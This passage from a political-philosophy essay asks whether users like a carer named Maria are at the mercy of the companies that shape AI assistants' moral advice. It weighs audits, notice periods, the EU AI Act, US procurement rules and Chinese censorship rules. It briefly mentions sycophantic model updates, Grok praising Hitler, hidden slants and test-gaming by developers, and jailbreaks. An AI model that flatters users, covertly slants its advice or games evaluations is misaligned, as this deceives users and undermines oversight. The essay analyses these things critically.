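Even-handedness tests come closer to showing what an assistant does. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests for political bias. Anthropic's test pairs matching requests from opposite sides of a dispute, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it, and compares how thoroughly and willingly the assistant answers. A similar test for Maria's question might compare the assistant's case for a care home with its case for keeping a parent at home.

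Such tests can detect changes that no single user could. Suppose the assistant used to mention Maria's exhaustion in the first half of its answer five times in ten, and does so three times in ten after the overnight change. If she asks every three weeks, she gets about 17 answers a year. Even if she kept them all, she would see a drop from eight or nine early mentions a year to about five, which could easily be chance. A tester who put her question to the old and new versions 200 times each would see a drop from about 100 to about 60, which chance would almost never produce. Maria needs a tester to do this for her, with access to the old version after the company has replaced it.

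The method has limits. Political disputes often have two recognizable sides, but there is no agreed list of positions on what a daughter owes her father. Maria also tells a long story about her family and asks what to do, rather than asking for an essay, so a realistic test would have to run through whole conversations with invented people like her. A company could also train its model to do well on any test it has seen. With an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI released the prompts it had used for evaluation. This let others repeat the work, but outside testers would also need some questions the company had never seen.

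### Who can force a change?

Maria can already complain by giving an answer a thumbs-down, writing to the company or posting about it online. OpenAI has also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and the behavior of its models. It used some of what it learned to modify the Model Spec, and admitted that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. All of this gives people voice, but the company decides whom to ask and which comments to act on. A thumbs-down also doesn't show why someone objected, and in 2025 such ratings helped make ChatGPT sycophantic.

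Opening complaints to everyone requires deciding who counts as "everyone". Maas considers this question for Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to target political messages at American voters. The people affected might be those whose data the firm took, those it targeted, or only those whose votes it changed. If it swung an election, they might include all Americans, or even a farmer in New Zealand. Maas concludes that people can be affected to different degrees. A sensible forum for complaints about assistants could give most weight to users and the relatives affected by their decisions, while still letting carers' groups or churches complain on behalf of people who haven't noticed any influence.

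Outside audits would give such a forum evidence to work with. Maas notes that European policymakers have often called for audits without making clear what they should involve, and thinks that a company's internal checks can't be enough. For moral advice, auditors would need to see the unpublished guidelines, the system prompts and a record of what the company changed and when. They would also need to test new versions before release. If the company can choose its auditor and drop one who causes trouble, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in auditing company accounts.

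An audit that ends in a report lets the public see what a developer is doing and perhaps contest it, but it gives the public control only if someone has to act on the findings. Regulators and courts are currently the most likely to do so, and the EU's AI Act gives them some power to act against manipulation.

The Act's ban on manipulative AI has been in force since February 2025, and companies that break it can face fines of up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. The ban is therefore an external check on a new owner who wanted to promote family duty, but a narrow one. A regulator would have to show that the overnight change was manipulative or deceptive, was likely to cause significant harm, appreciably impaired Maria's ability to make an informed decision, and led her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. If the company lied about neglect in care homes and she gave up her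 job as a result, a regulator might have a good case. But if it only moved the mention of her exhaustion from the first line to the last, every one of these points would be open to dispute.

People can report a suspected breach to a national authority, but they can't make it investigate, and it isn't easy for them to sue. Maas points out that courts are designed to handle harm to particular people, whereas the harm done by digital systems often shows up only in statistics. Maria's 17 answers illustrate the problem, since an auditor might prove that the assistant had changed without anyone being able to prove that the change had altered her decision. Maas discusses a proposed European directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused them damage, but the European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

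The companies have also influenced the rules. According to Maas, OpenAI persuaded European legislators not to put ChatGPT in the Act's high-risk category, which carries stricter duties. Technical standards will settle many of the Act's details, and the private bodies that write them often rely on industry employees. These employees need technical qualifications or industrial experience but no training in law or policy, even though they may have to decide what a human right requires of software. Pettit's condition of impartiality looks hard to meet if companies write part of their own regulation.

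A forum with limited powers could fill the gap by checking whether the company gave notice of a change, described it accurately and offered reasons it was willing to defend in public. If the company hadn't, the forum could order it to restore the old version until it did. This would protect Maria against a secret change without anyone having to rule on what daughters owe their fathers. Regulators should not decide how much weight an assistant gives to family duty, because a government with that power could become another master. The forum alone wouldn't stop a company from introducing a slant that it announced openly and defended badly, but users would at least know what they were getting.

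### Designing for non-domination

Maas has the most developed proposals for meeting republican demands during the design of AI, which Maas calls "design for non-domination". The aim is to make those who have power over an AI system answer for how they use it. Giving everyone equal power over the system would also end domination, but Maas rejects this as unrealistic because most people have neither the knowledge nor the wish to become developers.

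Established methods exist for involving the people affected by a technology in its design, but companies usually decide for themselves whether to use them. Maas wants participation to be enforceable. The law can't specify in advance which people every project must consult, since even two hospitals in the same country may diagnose and treat patients differently. It could instead require every design team to include an independent person or body trained in participatory design. This person or body would suggest whom to consult and check that the developers took the answers seriously. The developers would publish what people had told them and how they had used it, and participants could object if they thought their contributions had been misused.

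This comes fairly close to meeting Pettit's conditions. The published account of what people said and how the developers responded supplies reasons, and the independent member looks after inclusion. But it lacks a forum that can give orders. Maas makes the independent member mandatory but doesn't clearly give that member the power to stop a release. If the developers can listen and then proceed as planned, Maria's representatives can do little more than express their views in an organized way.

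Maas thinks regulation also fails to address the deeper problem of who owns the technology. One possibility is a cooperative owned by its workers or users, an idea Trebor Scholz has developed for online platforms. James Muldoon proposes a mixture of cooperatives, trusts and public bodies at local, regional, national and global levels, with each service run by the smallest body that can manage it. Others hope to run organizations through blockchain software that records and carries out members' votes.

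Ownership would give users full control if they could exercise their rights as owners in practice. A carers' cooperative might work well for a small adviser built on another developer's model, though it would depend on that developer. A cooperative with a hundred million members would have to delegate nearly everything to managers, and one member's vote would count for almost nothing. Maria would still need reasons, a fair hearing and a forum, even if she owned a tiny part of the company.

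### What users can control themselves

Hamilton uses Pettit's term "antipower" for the power people need over those who have power over them, and sees a little of it in existing products. Many social media platforms have a "Not Interested" button, and Apple lets people ask an app not to track them. Hamilton wants users to be able to see why an algorithm recommended something and easily override it. Companies may have a commercial reason to allow this, since customers often like having more control.

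Assistants already offer some user control. ChatGPT users, for example, can write standing instructions, choose a personality and delete what it remembers about them. Maria could write, "Always tell me the downsides of each choice for me as well as for my father." A company could also let users adjust the assistant's values directly, perhaps with a slider between duty to family and care for oneself, though this would make the question look simpler than it is.

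Most people seem to leave software settings unchanged, so most users may only ever see the company's default. On the republican view, being able to change the settings should still protect them, by the same reasoning that says power can make people unfree even when nobody uses it. A citizen who never goes to court is still safer because courts exist. Similarly, Maria can benefit from being able to change her settings even if she never does. But she has to know that the settings exist, and she needs some sign that it is time to use them. A hidden slant gives her no sign, so user control can't replace tests and notice.

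The developer also decides how far the controls go. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, businesses direct their apps within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Some boundaries are necessary, or Maria could tell the assistant to help her trick her father. Republicans would object only if the company could move the boundaries whenever it liked. A less obvious limit is that Maria writes her instruction in ordinary words, which the model has to interpret. If the company trained the model to satisfy her request with one dutiful sentence at the end, the instruction would still be in place but would do her little good. Auditors would have to check both that settings exist and that they work.

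A harder problem is that the assistant may already have influenced the person who chooses its settings. After two years of slanted advice, Maria might set the slider to duty herself. On Pettit's theory, she would be as free as before to choose the balanced setting, because it would still be open to her.

But republicans can make a different objection that doesn't need a theory of which values are really hers. A check has to be independent of the party it checks. If a king could choose all the members of his parliament, nobody would think that parliament controlled him, however sincerely its members agreed with him. If the company has shaped the preferences behind Maria's settings, those settings are a poor check on it for the same reason. The company therefore can't point to her settings as proof that she is in charge, though this doesn't show that she has become less free in choosing a care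 home.

Memory could make this worse. OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new section on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. This is generally sensible, because Maria shouldn't have to explain her situation every time. But an assistant might nudge her toward duty, remember her talking about duty, and then treat duty as her preference. It would then be following its own earlier influence while appearing to follow her. She could protect herself a little by writing her instructions early, asking for a delay before changes to them take effect, or sometimes putting the question to an assistant with no memory of her. A company could help by showing her which preferences she stated and which the model inferred.

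Giving users more control can also reduce protection for others. Maria's settings shouldn't let her override her father's interests. Settings also make the assistant harder to audit, because auditors would have to test many combinations and could miss a slant that appears only in a rare one.

Portable histories would make it easier for Maria to leave her assistant. European data protection law gives people a right to take the personal data they have provided to a company and move it elsewhere. That should cover what Maria has told her assistant about her father, but generally not what the company has inferred about her. She may be better off without the inferences, since a new assistant that used them might pick up the old one's slant. Like competition in general, portability helps only people who have noticed a reason to leave.

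Downloadable models give users the most complete protection against an overnight change. Several companies release models that people can run on their own machines, and once Maria had a copy, its maker couldn't alter it. The copy might still favor family duty because of how the company trained it. It would then be a little like the island whose masters have sailed away, where the effects of their rule remain but nobody can add to them.

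Running a capable model independently does free a user from one developer, but it takes equipment and some skill, and downloadable models are often weaker than the best ones that companies keep to themselves. Anyone who runs a copy can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, including those that protect people like Maria's father. Pettit wants everyone to have the same adequate level of protection, and a remedy that mostly serves engineers doesn't provide it. A carers' association could solve the technical problem by running a copy for Maria, but she would then depend on the association not to change it.

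### What would have to change for Maria

The table shows what each remedy would give her. "Control" means control over the developer's conduct, whether or not the developer agrees.

| Remedy | Sight | Voice | Exit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Of the company's aims | No | No | No |
| Notice before a change | Yes, if accurate | Only if someone must answer objections | Time to leave | No |
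| Outside even-handedness tests | Yes, for the slants they look for | No | Help in choosing a rival | No |
| Ratings and feedback | No | Yes | No | No |
| Audit that ends in a report | Yes | A little | No | No |
| Audit backed by a forum that can give orders | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Little | A complaint to an authority | No | In serious cases |
| Maas's independent member of the design team | Yes | Yes | No | Only with a power to stop a release |
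| User-owned cooperative | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | Shared with all the other members |
| Standing instructions and adjustable values | No | No | No | Some, while the company honors them |
| Portable history | Of what she has told it | No | Easier | No |
| Downloaded model | Some | No | Yes | Over later changes, not over the original training |

Almost none of the remedies in the table gives Maria control by itself, and most of those that companies already offer do not. To see how the remedies might work together, suppose again that her company wants the assistant to begin with parents' sacrifices and leave her exhaustion until the end.

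The company would have to tell an outside auditor about the change a few weeks ahead. The auditor would put questions like Maria's to the current and proposed versions, a few hundred times each, and find that the carer's own needs came later in the new version's answers. The company would then have to publish a notice that Maria could understand, such as "Our assistant will put more emphasis on what adult children owe their parents", and give its reasons. Maria might ignore the notice, but a carers' association probably wouldn't, and it could take its objection to a forum with the power to delay the change. If the company had described the change as a small improvement in tone, the forum could keep the old version running until the company published an honest description.

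If the company won, Maria would know what had changed. She could keep an instruction that the assistant always mention her own needs, and auditors would check that the instruction still worked. If that wasn't enough, she could take her history to another assistant, or to a copy of an older model that the association ran. Her father, or someone acting for him, could use the same forum if the company made the assistant too willing to help relatives get their way.

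Notice periods would be dangerous if they stopped companies from fixing mistakes. When an update made OpenAI's model flatter people in 2025, a notice period of several weeks could have delayed the update's withdrawal. The rules could allow a company to return immediately to a version that had already passed inspection, and to make urgent safety fixes if it reported them the same day. An unscrupulous company might label other changes urgent to avoid the notice period, so the auditor would have to review these fixes afterward and the forum would need the power to reverse them.

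The system would cost money and delay some changes users would like. Small companies might struggle to pay for audits, which could leave Maria with fewer assistants to choose from. It would make sense to put the heaviest duties on companies with the most users, and to apply them only to changes large enough for a test to detect. A company could still shift the assistant's emphasis a little each month, by less than the test could detect, so auditors would also have to compare each new version with one from a year or two earlier.

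## Can public control avoid replacing one master with another?

A forum that could overrule Maria's company would need a state to enforce its decisions, and a state could be a much worse master than a company because leaving her country is much harder than closing an app. If a government could tell every developer what to teach about family duty, she might also have no assistant to switch to that taught something different. She would be better off with the company if the only alternative were a ministry that wrote everyone's moral advice.

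### An equal share

Republicans still see a role for the state. On Pettit's democratic view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a state's power over its citizens isn't arbitrary if they share equally in controlling how the state uses it. Their control must have a real effect on policy and must not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. Pettit's rough test is whether people who lose a public decision can put it down to tough luck, rather than to a will that they have no part in controlling or that is set against people like them.

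If a country created a board to oversee the moral conduct of AI models, Pettit's test would require that ministers be unable to dismiss its members for an unwelcome ruling and that developers be unable to buy more influence over it than carers have. Maria's father would have to count as much as Maria, even though he has never used an assistant. Since elections come only every few years and the board might act every week, people would also need to be able to contest its decisions, which Pettit says requires reasons, open access and an impartial hearing.

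In a country of fifty million people, Maria's share of control would still be tiny. It would rarely get her the rule she wanted, but it would help prevent anyone else from setting the rule at will.

### The American government as a customer

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), models must be truthful when people ask for facts and must not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them. The order applies only to federal purchases, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

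Theorists of republican freedom might like parts of the order. It makes an exception for judgments that users can find out about, which treats an open slant as less objectionable than a hidden one, and vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. But DEI is the only dogma the order names, and the order's definition of it includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". People disagree about whether a model that brings up unconscious bias is reporting research or preaching. The order leaves that decision to officials who answer to a president who has already taken a side.

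The president's budget office, the OMB, set out the details that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents about each model and may ask for more, including system prompts and the results of tests for political bias. They must be able to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and must give their staff a way to report violations. The guidance lapses after two years unless the OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

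Companies then got some of the rules changed. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, drafted a standard contract clause in March 2026 and revised it in June. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision dropped the reference to DEI. It would also give contractors written notice, an explanation and a chance to fix the problem before they had to pay for removing a rejected model. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

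After more than 75 comments, the GSA issued a final version that mostly omits the "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. Later in October, the Pentagon told its buyers that complying with the White House's directives was mandatory and gave them sample contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

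None of this gives Maria any control. Contractors can negotiate and dispute a decision, and federal employees can report an answer that breaks the rules, but the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The government has given itself much of what she lacks. Under the GSA's clause, the government can test the model and stop using it, and contractors must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias.

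A government doesn't dominate the public just by choosing what to buy for its own offices. The executive order could still affect Maria if her developer preferred to maintain one model for all its customers. Her assistant's moral advice might then change with each president, since a president can revoke an order as easily as sign one.

### China's rules for public chatbots

The Chinese government's rules go much further because they apply to chatbots that companies offer to the public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, their output must reflect "socialist core values" and must not harm the nation's image. According to *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), companies reportedly prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism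 of the Communist Party.

Some of the rules would be popular almost anywhere. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) also require companies to make their services more transparent and accurate. The targets of a 2026 campaign included AI impersonation of real people and material harmful to children. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that officials removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and that the makers of chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen tightened their review of training material and answers.

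The regulator and several ministries decide what is acceptable, under a party that voters can't remove. The measures let users complain about a service that breaks the rules, but not about the rules themselves. Someone who thinks a chatbot should discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre has nowhere to take that complaint. American federal employees are in a similar position when they report a biased answer, but they can vote against the president's party, criticize the order in public and go to court over their rights.

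China is an awkward case for Lovett's procedural view, on which public and reliable rules are enough to control a power. China's rules limit what developers can do to their users, but "harming the nation's image" can mean almost anything, so the rules hardly limit the officials who apply them. Lovett can say the officials' power therefore remains arbitrary. A user in China may be less at the mercy of the company than Maria is and still be much less free than she is.

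The effects also reach people abroad. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when people wrote to them in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had influenced so much of the available training text. A Chinese speaker in Toronto may get a worse answer about Tiananmen than her English-speaking neighbor, even though no one at the company that built the model intended it.

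### A censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. Alignment methods make a model follow someone's intentions and values, and they work equally well whether those values are good or bad. A censor can leave documents out of the training text, which is expensive but affects what the model knows, or filter the model's answers, which is cheap but fairly superficial. Journalists apparently saw a filter when the Chinese model Yi-large wrote an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal.

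They count two things as clear misuse: violating internationally recognized human rights, and serving a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see the decisions or do anything about them. The second is close to the republican complaint, but a republican would object even before any misuse occurred.

The best reply is that censors don't need advanced research. A government can ban a model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, and several of their own examples involve crude methods such as keyword lists and system prompts. If those methods are enough, better alignment research adds little to a censor's power. Giving up that research, however, would make models more dangerous for everyone.

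This reply is good but incomplete. Crude attempts to change a model's views are easy to notice. When xAI told Grok to be less politically correct, Grok praised Hitler, causing a public outcry. Alignment research may remove this check on power by letting a company or government shift a model's views on one subject without changing anything else.

Ball and Hackemann don't want the research to stop, but they call for outside audits, competition between models, and tests for censorship that don't require the developer's cooperation. Such tests matter most when the state is the censor, because a state won't order an audit of its own censorship. They also discuss the idea that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, are a kind of "freedom insurance". Jailbreaks do protect people who know how to use them, but a republican wants protection for everyone.

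### Asking the public

If neither companies nor officials should decide alone, one alternative is to ask the people affected. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organizers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. Anthropic then trained a small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than the other model and was about as capable.

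This experiment showed that a company can train a model on rules written by the public. But the public's constitution didn't replace Anthropic's. In 2024 the company said it had adopted one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights. Nobody could have forced the company to adopt that principle or stopped it from dropping the rest.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and said beforehand that the results would not be binding for now. Its later pilot studies influenced the Model Spec, but the company left out some of the resulting proposals, such as allowing tailored political content. Leaving them out may well have been wise, but it also shows that the participants were only advisers.

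The GSA's consultation arguably changed more than either company's experiment did, since the agency rewrote a rule it was about to enforce. But the participants included some of the world's richest companies, and the GSA could have ignored them too. For a republican, the number of people consulted matters less than what happens when the organizer dislikes their answer. A company could give participants some control by agreeing in a contract to adopt the result unless an independent panel accepted its reasons for refusing.

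### Do votes justify the rules?

Even a binding vote might not settle the matter. Steingrüber and Baum raise two objections to the idea that a democratic process could justify the values in an AI. One is that the process itself needs justifying. Somebody has to decide who votes, how to count the votes and what people may say in the debate, and those decisions rest on moral assumptions that people may reasonably reject, such as that everyone's vote should count equally. A vote on the voting rules would need justifying in the same way.

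Their other objection is that people who disagree deeply may agree on very little. In Anthropic's experiment, participants fell into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the organizers wanted statements that both groups supported. The constitution left out proposals to put the common good ahead of individual liberty, or the reverse. But Maria's question is largely about how to weigh her own life against her family's needs. If the organizers had added a rule about that anyway, they would have imposed it on one of the groups.

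Steingrüber and Baum also consider a defense of voting that doesn't depend on agreement, which is that large groups tend to get things right. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that if each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing the correct answer, a majority of 101 voters has about an 84% chance, and a majority of 1,001 has more than 99.9%. The theorem requires the voters' judgments to be independent, and Steingrüber and Baum doubt that they usually are. Assistants could make them less so. If most voters had discussed family duty with the same assistant, its developer would have influenced the vote that was supposed to control it, and adding more voters who used that assistant wouldn't help much.

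A republican who relies on contestation can largely escape the objection about thin agreement, because contestation doesn't require Maria and her brother to agree on what she owes their father. They can live under a detailed rule that one of them dislikes, as long as either can challenge it with a real chance of getting it changed. But some rule has to apply while they argue, and whoever writes the first version has an advantage, because most people will never challenge it. The forum also needs grounds for upholding a complaint. Its members could probably agree that a company mustn't mislead users, but the original disagreement would return if they had to rule on how much a daughter should sacrifice.

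The objection about procedures is harder to answer. Rules about who may complain, and who hears the complaint, also rest on moral assumptions. People can challenge those rules too, but only through some other procedure. I think republicans should admit that they start from a moral claim some people will reject, namely that nobody should be at another's mercy. They can add that leaving the decision to the company is also a procedure, and one that is harder to justify to the people it affects.

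Steingrüber and Baum favor a mixture of expert judgment and public input. In one version, the public would say which considerations matter and experts could add any it missed. Republicans could accept this if the public could also overrule the experts.

### People who always lose

Equal votes don't guarantee equal control. Suppose a country holds 100 votes on how AI assistants should behave, and each splits 60 to 40. If people's views on one question don't predict their views on the others, a typical voter wins about 60 times. But if the same 40% lose every time, they have no control over the results despite having equal votes, and they can hardly attribute 100 defeats to tough luck. Pettit calls such groups sticky minorities and thinks a majority can dominate them.

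Suppose Maria belongs to a small religious community that considers it shameful to put a parent in a care home. The majority votes that AI assistants must always recommend professional care when a family caregiver is exhausted. Her community objects, loses, and expects to lose again next year. A right to contest the rule will help only if the forum that hears complaints can uphold one that most voters reject, so the majority must not be able to choose all the forum's members.

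Giving each group a veto would protect the community better. Anthropic's organizers did something similar when they looked for support in both groups, but that is also why the resulting rules gave so little guidance on cases like Maria's. If more groups had vetoes, the rules would give even less.

Unlike most laws, assistants can differ from one person to the next, so public control doesn't have to impose one set of values on everyone. A country can't have two speed limits on the same road, but Maria's assistant can follow her community's view of family duty while her neighbor's follows another. The public could require honesty, notice of changes and settings that work from every developer, and leave the rest to users. A minority would then be outvoted far less often on questions that matter to it.

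This doesn't work for rules that protect other people. If Maria's community thought that a daughter may decide for her father without asking him, it would be outvoted on that too, and a republican should side with the majority, because the rule protects the father from his daughter. The community might reply that majorities always think they are protecting someone. Majorities are sometimes wrong about that, which is a reason to let the community keep challenging the rule, but not to suspend it in the meantime.

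People in other countries have even less control than a permanent minority. If the American public had perfect control over a board that set the values of American models, a user in Nairobi would still have no vote on it. For her, the board would be rather like the British Parliament that Priestley said could take the colonists' last penny. Her own government could demand a say, but it might be a worse master than the board. She would be safer if the board checked only whether developers were honest about their models' values, and left her free to choose among the models.
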